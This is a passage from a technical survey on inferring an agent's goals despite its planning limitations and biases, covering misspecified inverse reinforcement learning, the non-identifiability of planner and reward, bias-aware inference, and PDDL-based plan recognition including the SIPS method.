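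The observer can't avoid this problem by considering only large rewards, because a reward function can contain very large numbers and still consist almost entirely of shaping, with a tiny remainder that determines the ranking. Skalse and Abate prove that the problem persists if the observer considers every reward function of a given size.

### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe the reward by a list of parameters θ, and their observer chooses the values that make the observed actions most probable. This gives a single estimate instead of a posterior. The estimate equals the most probable reward under Bayesian IRL with a uniform prior.

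Hong and colleagues first prove that when actions are continuous, a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the observer's model and still lead to an error in the inferred reward of more than half the maximum. Their proof constructs a person who fits the model except for being unusually likely to take the exact actions in the record. They consider such a person unlikely in practice, because someone who overvalues one action would normally overvalue similar actions too.

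Their positive result is a bound on the expected error:

E‖θ̂ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D.

Here θ̂ is the inferred value, θ\* is the true one, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's actual action probabilities and the model's, averaged over the states the person visits. Halving D halves the bound on the squared error.

The bound requires two assumptions. First, the true parameters must be the only ones that best explain the data under the correct model. Second, the action probabilities must be strongly log-concave in θ, meaning that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards at a rate of at least c as θ changes. This curvature gives the likelihood a single, reasonably sharp peak.

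The bound has a short proof when data is unlimited. Because of the curvature, moving from θ̂ to θ\* lowers the model's average log-likelihood by at least (c/2)‖θ̂ − θ\*‖². The average log-likelihood at θ\* is only D below the highest that any model could achieve, so the drop is at most D and the squared distance is at most 2D/c.

The assumption about curvature can fail even in simple problems. Hong and colleagues give the example of a 3×3 grid in which moving up from the centre is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. An agent that often moves up could have a low or a high θ, so the likelihood has two peaks.

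Even when the assumption holds, the bound can be loose. Suppose an agent with β = 1 chooses between an action worth θ and one worth 0, where θ can be anything from −5 to 5. At the ends of that range, the agent almost always makes the same choice, so its choices provide little information about the exact value of θ. The curvature c is only about 0.0066 there, so 2/c is about 300. With a divergence of 0.01, the bound allows an error of about 1.7 in θ.

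Hong and colleagues also derive a bound on D for a wrong discount factor, which is proportional to the mismatch. With two actions, rewards of up to 2, and discount factors of 0.94 and 0.95, the bound allows D to be as large as 27. That is far too large to guarantee an accurate reward, so the practical support for their view comes mainly from the experiments.

### Grids, landers and ten people

In the first experiments, a simulated agent crossed 8×4 grids, avoiding lava, to reach either a goal worth 3 or a nearer waypoint worth 1. Each move went in the wrong direction 30% of the time, and the true discount factor γ was 0.98. The observer had to infer the goal's value from 64 possibilities between 1 and 4. Hong and colleagues gave the agent either too much confidence in its control over its movements or too low a discount factor, and gradually increased the bias. On all three grids, small differences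 between the agent's policy and the observer's model of it led to small errors in the inferred reward, and the error grew less than proportionally to the difference.

The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, where the unknown parameter was the horizontal position of the landing pad. The simulated pilots either misjudged the effect of engine power or hadn't finished learning the task. The observer saw 10,000 actions and considered 32 possible positions for the pad.

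Finally, they recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to allow too little for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate them, then gradually moved the observer's model from near-optimal play towards this policy. The inferred position of the landing pad became steadily more accurate, and there was no sign that a small error in the model could cause a large error in the inferred reward.

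These experiments tested realistic mistakes, including those of real people, but the reward function in every task had only one unknown number. The observer knew the rest, so it couldn't explain the behaviour by shaping the rewards.

### Why both results can be true

The two sets of results make different assumptions:

| | Skalse and Abate | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible rewards | All reward functions, or all those of a given size | Rewards with parameters that the data identify uniquely |
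| Behavioural model | Continuous, or unaffected by shaping or redistribution | Strongly log-concave |
| Measure of error | How differently the two rewards rank policies | Squared distance between the parameters |
| Type of guarantee | For every true reward | For the average error when the assumptions hold |

Assuming strong log-concavity excludes the cases that the negative theorems rely on. If θ contains a separate reward for every transition, some changes in θ are pure shaping and leave the action probabilities unchanged. The curvature in those directions is zero, so no positive c exists. The linear bound therefore doesn't apply to a completely unknown reward function, but it can apply to a few parameters whose effects on behaviour are easy to distinguish.

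The same mistake can also be small by one measure of error and large by another. In the example with values of 0.01 and −0.01, reversing the two values changes each by only 0.02, which is a tiny error by Hong and colleagues' measure and the largest possible error by Skalse and Abate's. Which measure is more useful depends on what the observer does with the inferred reward. A helper that chooses the wrong action in that situation loses only 0.02, but the reversal could be serious if the helper uses the inferred reward somewhere the same preference has much larger consequences.

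Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring distance between parameters, and for assuming a unique best-fitting reward, which they say most real problems lack. These are good reasons not to rely on the linear bound in general. But their own theorems also cover reward functions that few observers would find plausible. With the potential of 25 in the row of cells, explaining a walk to a goal worth 1 requires rewards between −25 and 22.5. A prior that favours small or sparse rewards would make that explanation very improbable. Skalse and Abate accept that a prior can help this way. If the true reward is very probably in a restricted set, and the observer always chooses from that set, a guarantee that covers only that set is enough.

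In Bayesian IRL, the prior therefore determines which rewards are favoured among those that fit equally well, and it can exclude the extreme rewards that turn a small modelling error into a large error in the inferred reward. If the prior is wrong, it does both poorly.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites the negative results as a reason not to assume a behavioural model, and instead learns from examples of behaviour with known rewards. It says Skalse and Abate showed that a wrong model almost always produces an incorrect reward. That is true if the inferred reward must rank every policy correctly, but too strong if it only needs to have the right optimal policies.

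*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) separates errors in estimating the agent's policy and Q-values from errors in the behavioural model. Better estimation can reduce the first kind. If the behavioural model is wrong, the calculation still gives a well-defined reward, but it may not be the agent's. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) addresses a third source of error, ambiguity in the reward, by choosing rewards that remain useful despite it.

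Villin and colleagues gave a more optimistic result about misspecification in November 2026. Their guarantees still hold if the expert isn't optimal in the way the observer assumes, for instance because the observer has the wrong β, but with an additional error proportional to the expert's suboptimality. This is compatible with the worst-case theorems, because Villin and colleagues measure the value a policy loses rather than whether the rewards rank every policy correctly. They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features with weights of limited size.

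The result is more reassuring when the observed agent is a competent expert than when it plans badly, because a small loss of performance adds only a small error. An agent that uses its only key on the wrong door loses the whole value of the gem, and the added error can be correspondingly large.

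## Can an agent's limitations be inferred together with its goals?

An observer who doesn't know how an agent plans could try to infer this along with the agent's goals. If the agent spends its only key on the wrong door, the observer might conclude that it wants the blue gem but overlooks doors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't support this conclusion, however much of it the observer sees.

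### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all the agent's skill, biases and limits. They assume the observer already knows the agent's whole policy π, including what it would do in states it has never reached. The observer must then find the right pair (p, R) among all those with p(R) = π.

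Every reward function belongs to at least one such pair, because a planner could ignore the reward and always return π. Several odd explanations therefore fit any behaviour perfectly:

- The agent has no goal. Its reward is zero everywhere, and its planner returns π regardless.
- The agent wants to do exactly what it does. It gets a reward of 1 for the action π takes in each state and 0 for any other, and it always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
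- The agent wants the opposite and always fails. It gets −1 for the action π takes and 0 for any other, and it always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The true pair of planner p and reward R also has a mirror image, in which the reward is −R and the planner reverses the sign of any reward before planning as p would. If the agent perfectly maximises R, its mirror image perfectly minimises −R. An agent that walks straight to the blue gem may want it, or may hate it and be as bad as possible at avoiding it. The two behave identically in every maze, so new environments can't separate them, although they sometimes can with shaped rewards.

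A helper that can't rule out any reward function risks a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the helper does, its regret (another name for policy loss) under some reward function is at least half the largest possible regret. Suppose the largest possible regret, M, comes from following policy π′ under reward function R. The helper's regrets under R and −R add up to at least M, because under −R it could have followed π′ instead. At least one of the two regrets is therefore M/2 or more.

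### Why simplicity doesn't help

The usual way to exclude absurd explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. But a short program can turn the true planner and reward into any of the absurd pairs. It can run the planner to get the policy π, then build either a planner that always returns π or a reward that π maximises. It can also put a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward.

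They call a programming language reasonable if these operations add at most c bits, for some small c. They prove that, in such a language, the three odd pairs are within c bits of the simplest pair that fits the behaviour, and the mirror image is within c bits of the true pair. They don't prove that any particular language is reasonable, and they acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest code.

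They also conjecture that the explanation people would endorse is much more complex than the odd ones. It would have to specify the exact size of every bias, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay for chocolate or for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds about it. These arguments are reasonable, but they don't prove the conjecture.

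The proved part is a serious problem even without the conjecture. Under a prior that halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit, the true pair can be at most 2^c times as probable as any of these rivals. If c is 10, the true pair could still be about 1,000 times as probable, but this factor depends on the choice of language, which the agent's behaviour can't settle. If the conjecture is true, the prior favours the rivals over the true pair.

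Inferring an agent's limitations together with its goals requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that observation can't supply. Bayesian IRL makes one by fixing a positive β, which excludes agents that prefer worse actions. People must also share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about what someone else wants and where that person went wrong.

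Knowing how an agent reaches its decisions can also help. In one of the paper's examples, Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls, although Bob is betting as if his is even stronger. She may want the money and think her cards will probably win, or she may want Bob to win and think his confidence is justified. If her decision procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above half, she probably wants the money. If it estimates that chance from Bob's manner and calls when it is below half, she wants to lose. The observer must know what the quantities in the procedure represent, which is much harder with a brain than with a labelled program.

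### Specifying the biases in advance

An observer can assume which kinds of bias an agent might have and infer only their strength. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward d steps away by 1 + kd and can make an agent abandon its plans.

Suppose k = 1, and the agent values a doughnut at 10 and a meal at a vegetarian café at 16. At first the doughnut shop is six steps away and the café eight, so their discounted values are 10/7 (about 1.4) and 16/9 (about 1.8), and the agent sets off for the café. Five steps later, the discounted values are 10/2 = 5 for the doughnut and 16/4 = 4 for the meal, so the agent turns into the doughnut shop. With ordinary discounting, the meal would be worth 1.6γ² times as much as the doughnut at both points, so the agent's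 preference would never reverse.

A naive agent doesn't foresee the reversal, while a sophisticated one does and may take a longer route to avoid passing the shop. The observer computes a joint posterior over the agent's preferences, its beliefs, its type (including whether it discounts at all), k and β. The observer can learn a lot from the change of plan. If the observer knows that k = 1 and that a doughnut is worth 10, and the agent makes no random slips, the meal must be worth more than 12.9, because the agent set out for it, and less than 20, because the agent gave in to the doughnut.

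In the main test, an agent went to a doughnut shop on two trips and took a long route to the café on a third. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, whereas a model without inconsistent discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% chose the café. That is within the paper's seven-point margin of error of an even split, so it is weak evidence that people agree with the model, though they evidently didn't just count visits.

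When another group explained why an agent had passed one doughnut shop and stopped at another, some suggested a false belief: the agent didn't know the nearer shop was open. The three leading explanations were the same for the model and the participants, both for this trip and for one that took the long route to the café. But these experiments compare the model with human judgement, not with an agent's known preferences. If an agent has a bias that the model doesn't include, the observer has to attribute its effects to a preference, a false belief or noise.

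### Learning the biases from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) avoids the need for a list of possible biases by training a neural network to act as the planner. The method assumes that the agent plans in the same way across similar tasks. This alone doesn't rule out an agent that has the opposite reward and plans to minimise it, which would behave identically, so the paper tests two further assumptions. One version of the method assumes that the agent's reward is known in some tasks and learns the planner from those. The other assumes that the agent is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

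The tests of both methods used 14×14 grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares and 12 simulated demonstrators: an optimal agent, five with biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and a noisy version of each of these six. Each method had 8,000 demonstrations, and the version with known rewards was given the rewards for 7,000 of them. The table gives the reward earned by acting on the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum and averaged over the demonstrators.

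| Observer's planner | Six without noise | Six with noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal agents | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network trained on Boltzmann agents | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Network learned from known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Network started near optimal, then adjusted | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Exact planner that assumes near-optimal behaviour | 96 | 48 | 72 |

Learning the planner did better on average than assuming one. Shah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the network's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of learning, because the exact planner scored 98% with the optimal demonstrator and the learned ones only about 87%. The exact planner's advantage holds for all the demonstrators without noise, including the biased ones. It did far worse with noisy demonstrators, so the comparison depends on how noisy real agents are.

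Without the assumption of near-optimality, the network learned the planner and rewards together from a random start, and the inferred rewards earned only 3% of the maximum. Yet this version predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions better than any other in new grids with the walls moved, getting 72% right, compared with 64% for the version that started near optimal. Its planner and reward jointly explained the behaviour but were individually wrong, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem permits. Accurate prediction, even in new environments, is therefore poor evidence that an observer has found the agent's goal.

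### Learning a policy for each goal

If the observer has demonstrations labelled with their goals, it can also skip the planner. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) trains a separate imitation policy for each candidate goal. It then compares a new agent's first few actions with what each policy would do and picks the goal whose policy matches best. For example, someone may always walk to the grocery shop through a park to the north, even though an eastern route is just as short. If this person sets off east, GRAIL can infer that they are going to work.

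Elhadad and colleagues built a version of this example in a 9×9 grid with two goals, and showed each method the first 20–40% of a path. All three variants of GRAIL had an F1 score of 1, which means perfect recognition. The baseline, GRAQL, scored between 0.3 and 0.5. It learns Q-values for each goal by trial and error and compares the agent's actions with a softmax policy. GRAQL is related to Bayesian IRL with a list of goals, but the study didn't test Bayesian IRL itself.

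When agents acted optimally, GRAQL beat the simplest variant, which copies the demonstrated actions directly, in all nine settings. GRAQL's advantage was smaller when agents made unnecessary turns. With six goals and 30% of the path visible, it scored 0.57, while the simplest variant scored 0.84.

GRAIL recognises goals despite an agent's habits, but it doesn't identify the habits or separate them from the goal. Each demonstration is labelled with the demonstrator's goal, and these labels supply the missing assumption. In the grid experiments, each policy learned from seven demonstrations, and the test used three more with the same artificial habit. If an agent had a different habit, or a goal that isn't among the labelled goals, GRAIL could easily infer the wrong goal.

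### Inferring planning budgets and beliefs

An observer can use the same approach to infer how far ahead an agent plans. Suppose an agent ignores everything beyond a horizon of either 5 or 10 steps. A gem 3 steps away is worth 1 to it, and a gem 8 steps away is worth either 0.5 or 2. All four combinations of horizon and value are equally likely at first. If the agent takes the near gem, this excludes only the combination of a 10-step horizon and a far gem worth 2, so the probability that the far gem is worth 2 falls from 1/2 to 1/3. An observer who assumed the 10-step horizon would be certain that the far gem is worth 0.5.

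On another day the far gem is only 4 steps away, and the agent takes it instead of the near one. So the far gem must be worth 2 and the horizon must be 5. The observer can infer both the limitation and the goal from two well-chosen situations, but only because the observer already knows what form the limitation takes. Armstrong and Mindermann mention earlier work by Hula and colleagues, who inferred an opponent's planning depth and impulsivity in simple economic games.

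*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) describes limited effort more generally. Its agent maximises expected reward minus three penalties, which grow as the agent's choices, model of the environment and belief updates depart from defaults. The weights on these penalties indicate how flexible the agent is in each respect. The observer fixes some parts of the description, which the paper calls normative, and learns the rest.

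Beliefs are hard to separate from rewards because each can compensate for the other. An agent that keeps trying a lock may think the lock opens 20% of the time and value the contents at 5, or think it opens half the time and value them at 2. Either way, the agent expects a reward of 1 per attempt. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reduces this ambiguity with a prior that favours accurate beliefs about the environment, with its strength set by a parameter λ.

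They tested the method on a 5×5 grid where the only goal was one corner, using 100 demonstrations. They expressed rewards as target probabilities, so the corner's true value was 1. With λ = 0.001, the estimate for the corner was only 0.21, and the inferred beliefs included impossible diagonal moves towards the goal. With λ = 0.5, the estimate was 0.43, and most of the remaining probability was on nearby squares. Raising λ to 10 made little further difference.

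On simulated robots, the two versions of the method outperformed the other algorithms in six of nine settings. But these tests measured the learned policy's performance, not whether the method could recover a false belief. Wei and colleagues leave priors for biased demonstrators to future work.

An agent's limitations may also change while the observer watches. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that start out poor at a task and improve, which violates Bayesian IRL's assumption that the agent's policy is fixed. The paper considers learners whose average regret shrinks towards zero and learners that gradually approach a Boltzmann policy. It proves guarantees for some inference methods and proves that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

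### When mistakes reveal more than success

An agent's limitations can make its goal easier to infer. Suppose one action is worth 1, 2, 3 or 4 to an agent and the alternative is worth 0. An optimal agent always takes the valuable action, so an observer can't tell from its behaviour which of the four values is right. A Boltzmann agent with β = 1 takes it 73%, 88%, 95% or 98% of the time, so an observer who knows β and sees enough choices can identify the value. Distinguishing a value of 3 from one of 4 with any confidence requires well over a hundred choices.

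Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove a general version of this. They measure how informative an agent is by the mutual information between its reward and its policy, which is how much knowing the policy reduces uncertainty about the reward. In some families of problems, an optimal policy reveals nothing about the reward, while a Boltzmann policy identifies it completely, however many candidate rewards there are.

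Chan and colleagues also simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and an illusion of control, in 20 random decision processes, each with 64 possible reward functions. The observer knew exactly how the agent was irrational. With 30 observed actions, every kind except a distorted perception of gains and losses had at least one setting that revealed more about the reward function than optimal behaviour did. The comparison used the best setting of each kind, so the result shows only that irrationality can help the observer.

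A driving simulation showed how short-sighted planning can reveal more about an agent's goals. A car had to merge into traffic, and the observer considered four possible reward functions. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, it merged in much the same way under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing. When it planned only three steps ahead, it still merged under some rewards, but under those that put enough weight on speed it went off the road to overtake. Watching the three-step driver reduced the observer's uncertainty by about as much as ruling out two of the four reward functions.

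The benefit depends on having roughly the right model of the agent. When the observer assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10, its inferences about irrational agents were sometimes worse than its prior. Knowing the right kind of irrationality but not its exact strength was often enough to beat the Boltzmann model. Even confusing two forms of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a limited horizon, did less harm than assuming Boltzmann rationality. However, all the agents were simulated, and a real person may have several biases at once.

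### Demonstrations meant to teach

Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. People already depart from efficient behaviour when they want to be understood. Ho and colleagues, who found that people asked to show a goal chose more revealing routes, model such a demonstrator as

P(path | R, showing) ∝ P(R | path)^η.

The term on the right is the posterior of an observer who thinks the demonstrator is only doing the task, and η sets how strongly the demonstrator favours paths that reveal the goal. Suppose two routes lead to a goal, and an agent only doing the task would take either with equal probability. One route would leave the observer 83% sure of the goal and the other 50% sure. A demonstrator who is teaching takes the clearer route 62% of the time with η = 1 and 73% of the time with η = 2.

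In a second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or lost them two points. People only doing the task took efficient routes. Those showing the task to a partner made detours over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and went back and forth between different safe colours.

An observer trying to infer these people's limitations could mistake the detours for bad planning, or for a liking for coloured tiles. Even so, a standard IRL algorithm with no model of teaching estimated the tiles' rewards more accurately from demonstrations meant to teach than from ordinary ones. An efficient route that never touches an orange tile provides little evidence about whether orange is safe.

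## How do logic-based methods infer a goal by planning toward it?

To learn from an agent's mistakes, an observer has to assume something about how the agent plans. One way is to run a planning program for each candidate goal and compare its plans with what the agent did. Most methods that work this way describe the world and the goals as logical facts, because fast general-purpose planners take problems in that form. The methods are called logic-based because of this description, but many still use Bayes' rule to assign probabilities to the candidate goals. These differ from Bayesian IRL mainly in how they calculate the likelihood.

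### A door and a key in PDDL

Planners commonly read problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998. A domain file sets out the rules, and a problem file adds a situation and a goal. JuliaPlanners' *Getting Started* shows this division in PDDL.jl, the interpreter that SIPS uses. A small problem might have a hall with a storeroom on one side and a locked vault on the other:

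```
(:objects hall store vault - room
          key1 - key   yellow blue - gem)
(:init (at hall) (locked vault)
       (next hall store) (next store hall)
       (next hall vault) (next vault hall)
       (in key1 store) (in yellow store) (in blue vault))
(:goal (has blue))
```

Each bracketed item after `:init` is a fact, and a state is the set of facts that are true. Anything missing from the list is false, so the agent starts without a key. The domain file describes how actions change the facts. This is the action for unlocking a room:

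```
(:action unlock
  :parameters (?k - key ?from ?to - room)
  :precondition (and (at ?from) (next ?from ?to)
                     (has ?k) (locked ?to))
  :effect (and (not (has ?k)) (not (locked ?to))))
```

The names with question marks are variables. The preconditions are the facts that must hold before the agent can act: it is in a neighbouring room, it has a key, and the other room is locked. The effects make two facts false, so the key is gone and the room is open. In general, an action that adds the facts Add and deletes the facts Del turns a state s into

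s′ = (s ∪ Add) \ Del.

One description covers every combination of key and room. With three keys and five locked rooms, each with one entrance, it stands for 15 specific actions, which *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) calls ground actions. The rules are also easy to change. In a game that Ying and colleagues use, keys and locks have colours, and the unlock action has the extra precondition that their colours match. When the colour rule changes, they prompt a language model to rewrite this one action.

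The full list of states would be far longer than the description, since a hundred true-or-false facts allow about 10^30 states. Value iteration works through the states one by one, whereas a planner starts from the current state and generates others only as its search reaches them. In the example, the only possible first action is to move to the store. The shortest plan for the blue gem has six actions: move to the store, pick up the key, move back, unlock the vault, enter it and pick up the gem.

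Even when a problem has a compact description, a search can go through an enormous number of states. Planners therefore use a heuristic, a quick estimate of the distance to the goal. A common heuristic ignores everything that actions make false and estimates the distance in this easier problem. There, a key never gets used up, so one key opens every door. The estimate is useful in many domains, but it is too low in mazes where an agent can run out of keys.

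Bayesian IRL can use the same descriptions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran both SIPS and their Bayesian IRL baseline on PDDL problems, so the language doesn't account for the difference between the two methods.

### Plan recognition as planning

Early programs for recognising plans mostly compared an agent's actions with a handwritten library of plans. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaced the library with a planner. The method needs only the domain, the initial state and a list of candidate goals. It keeps a goal if at least one optimal plan for reaching it includes all the observed actions in the order they were observed, possibly with other actions in between.

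In one example, an agent rearranges a tower of lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". The observer sees it take T off A, take R off E, and later pick T up from the table. T isn't part of "year", and in "yeast" it is the bottom block, so in both cases an efficient agent would put it down once and leave it. Only "tray", with T on top, gives the agent a reason to pick T up again.

This rule leaves no room for mistakes, and a single unnecessary step can eliminate every goal. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, therefore replaced it with a probability. For each goal G they compare two costs: c(G,O), the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions O, and c(G,¬O), the cost of the cheapest plan that doesn't. The odds of seeing those actions are then

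P(O | G) / P(¬O | G) = exp(−β [c(G,O) − c(G,¬O)]),

and Bayes' rule gives the posterior over goals. Here β multiplies differences in plan cost instead of differences in Q-values, but it has the same role as in Boltzmann rationality.

An ordinary planner can calculate both costs. The observer adds to the domain a marker fact that becomes true once the agent has completed the observed actions in order. The planner then solves two problems for each goal, one to reach it with the marker true and one to reach it with the marker false.

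Ramírez and Geffner illustrate the method with an agent that takes an inefficient route across an 11×11 grid. A straight step costs 1 and a diagonal step costs √2. After six steps, a plan to reach goal A costs about 11.2 if it includes the observed steps and 8.1 if it doesn't, a difference of 3.2. The difference for goal C is only 0.8. With β = 1 and equal priors, C is about 7.5 times as probable as A. The 2009 rule would have excluded A, C and the agent's true goal.

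The comparison with c(G,¬O) favours goals for which the agent's behaviour is needed for an optimal plan over goals that merely allow it. Suppose an agent that can't move diagonally takes one step up. One goal is directly above it, and the other two are above it to the left and right. The step is part of an optimal plan for all three. The agent could reach either side goal just as quickly by first moving sideways towards it, but starting sideways would add two steps to the route to the goal directly above. With β = 1, the posterior is 47% for the goal directly above and 27% for each of the others.

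The formula uses only the best plan of each type. If a goal has four optimal plans and only one includes the observed actions, those actions should have a probability of about one quarter, but the formula gives one half. Ramírez and Geffner accept this approximation, which is most accurate when the best plan is much more likely than the rest.

How long the inference takes depends on the planner. With 20 possible words and half of the agent's actions visible, an optimal planner took an average of 1,423 seconds per problem, and the true word was always among the most probable. A fast planner that stopped at its first solution took 53 seconds, but the true word was among the most probable only 54% of the time. An intermediate planner, limited to 240 seconds, was as accurate as the optimal one. The agents followed optimal plans, so the test measured how approximate planning affects the inference,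 not how well the method handles agents' mistakes. Planners have kept improving since then. In *Planning as Goal Recognition*, Rosa, Honorio and colleagues (2026) used goal recognition to improve top-scoring planners by making them first explore the partial plans that look most aimed at the goal.

### A worked example, and two ways to fail

Many researchers use a simpler version. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give it in the supplement to their paper on SIPS. With equal priors,

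P(g | actions) ∝ exp(−β [cost of the route so far, continued optimally to g − cost of the cheapest plan for g]).

The probability of a goal thus falls exponentially with the extra cost of the observed route. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) also compares an optimal plan with one that must contain the observed actions. In the example of the single step up, this version can't distinguish between the three goals. The step adds no cost for any of them, so each still has a probability of one third.

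In the hall with the storeroom and the vault, the cheapest plan for the yellow gem has two actions and the cheapest plan for the blue gem has six. Suppose the agent fetches the key and returns to the hall. With β = 1:

| Latest action | Extra cost if the goal is yellow | Extra cost if the goal is blue | Belief in blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to the store | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Pick up the key | 1 | 0 | 73% |
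| Move back to the hall | 3 | 0 | 95% |

The first move is on the way to both gems, so it doesn't change the observer's belief. The blue gem is further away, but this doesn't lower its probability, because the formula compares each route with the best route to the same goal. The method therefore avoids the bias towards nearer goals that discounting causes in Bayesian IRL.

It has more trouble with agents that turn back. The earlier agent wants the blue gem but walks six steps to the first door before going back for a second key. Each step towards the door adds two steps to the route for the blue gem and none to the route for the yellow one. At the door, the blue gem's route is 12 steps longer than it needed to be, and the odds are about 160,000 to 1 in favour of yellow. Each step back then adds two steps to the yellow gem's route. After three steps back, the odds are still about 400 to 1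 for yellow, and they become even only when the agent is back where it started. The Boltzmann model is just as slow to recover, but it gives yellow much lower odds in the meantime.

If the agent makes its goal unreachable, the method rules out the true goal. Suppose the hall also has a locked cupboard that shares a wall with the vault. The agent wants the blue gem, assumes that the cupboard leads to it, and uses the only key there. No plan that includes this action can reach the blue gem, so its cost is infinite and its probability falls from 95% to zero. The yellow gem's probability rises to 100%, although the agent has just walked away from it to unlock the cupboard.

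Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found the same pattern in two of their mazes. In one, the agent wasted its key and could then reach only the yellow gem, and the method inferred that yellow was its goal. In the other, the agent could no longer reach any gem. The formula then divides zero by zero, and their program returned to equal probabilities for all three gems, including one it had already ruled out.

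An agent may believe it can reach a goal that is actually out of reach. Persiani and Hellström's *Inference of the Intentions of Unknown Agents in a Theory of Mind Setting* uses the same exponential formula to infer beliefs and goals together. In their example, a person walks towards a closed door without first taking its key. The best explanation may be that the person believes the door is open, since the walk would then be perfectly efficient. In the cupboard example, an observer who allows for a false belief about a passage to the vault could keep blue as a candidate. This requires a much larger search, over possible worlds as well as goals. It also treats the agent's mistake as a gap in its knowledge, so an agent that knows the whole map but doesn't think far enough ahead needs a different model.

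### An agent that plans a little at a time

SIPS gives the agent a planner that often stops before it finds a complete plan. The simulated agent works as follows:

1. It has one goal from the list, which the observer samples from the prior.
2. It draws a search budget at random, which is the largest number of states it will examine before acting.
3. It searches for a route to the goal until it finds one or the budget runs out. If the budget runs out, it settles for a partial plan that leads to the last state it selected, usually one that looks close to the goal.
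4. It follows the plan exactly.
5. When the plan ends, or the agent finds itself in a state that the plan didn't foresee, it draws a new budget and searches again from there.

The budget comes from a negative binomial distribution. After each state, the agent continues with probability q, and it stops the r-th time it fails to continue. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set q to 0.95 and r to 2 in their main tests, which gives an average budget of 38 states and a most common budget of about 19. About 3% of budgets exceed 100 states. Very short searches are also fairly rare, on the reasoning that they would be of little use to the agent.

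The search is a noisy version of A\*, a standard algorithm that always explores the state with the lowest estimated total cost. For a state s this is f(s) = c(s) + h(s), where c(s) is the cost of getting there and h(s) is the heuristic distance from there to the goal. The agent in SIPS instead picks the next state with probability

P(s) ∝ exp(−f(s)/ν),

where ν is the search noise. With ν = 0.1, as in the main tests, a state whose estimated cost is lower by one step is about 22,000 times as likely to be picked. The noise therefore does little more than break ties. Most of the agent's bad plans come from small budgets and from a heuristic that misjudges distances.

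In the gem maze, the heuristic measures distance and ignores doors. An agent that wants the blue gem will therefore see the squares next to the first door as promising, even if a second door is behind it. If the search budget runs out there, the agent walks to the first door and plans again. This second search may be long enough for the agent to discover that it needs a second key and go back for one. If the partial plan also includes opening the first door with the only key, the agent may discover too late that it needs another.

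The agent's planning involves randomness, but it carries out the resulting plan deterministically, so a single search that stopped too early can lead it to take six steps towards the wrong door.

### The observer's side

The observer would have to add up the probabilities of every sequence of plans that could have produced the behaviour to compute the posterior exactly. SIPS approximates this sum with a particle filter, which tracks a limited number of weighted hypotheses. Each hypothesis, or particle, consists of a goal and a plan made by one simulated agent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used 10 particles for each goal in their main tests and 30 for the mazes with backtracking and failed plans.

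When the observer sees a new state, SIPS first extends the particles, running the planner only for those whose plans don't already cover this step. Bayesian IRL and plan recognition as planning both need a complete solution for every goal, whereas SIPS plans each hypothesis only as far as the observed agent has got.

SIPS then multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of the observed state, given the state that the particle predicted. It assumes that the error in each observed coordinate follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25 squares, and that each true-or-false fact has a 5% chance of being observed wrongly. If a particle's prediction is one square off, its weight falls by a factor of about 3,000 relative to a correct one. Each wrong fact reduces the weight by a further factor of 19.

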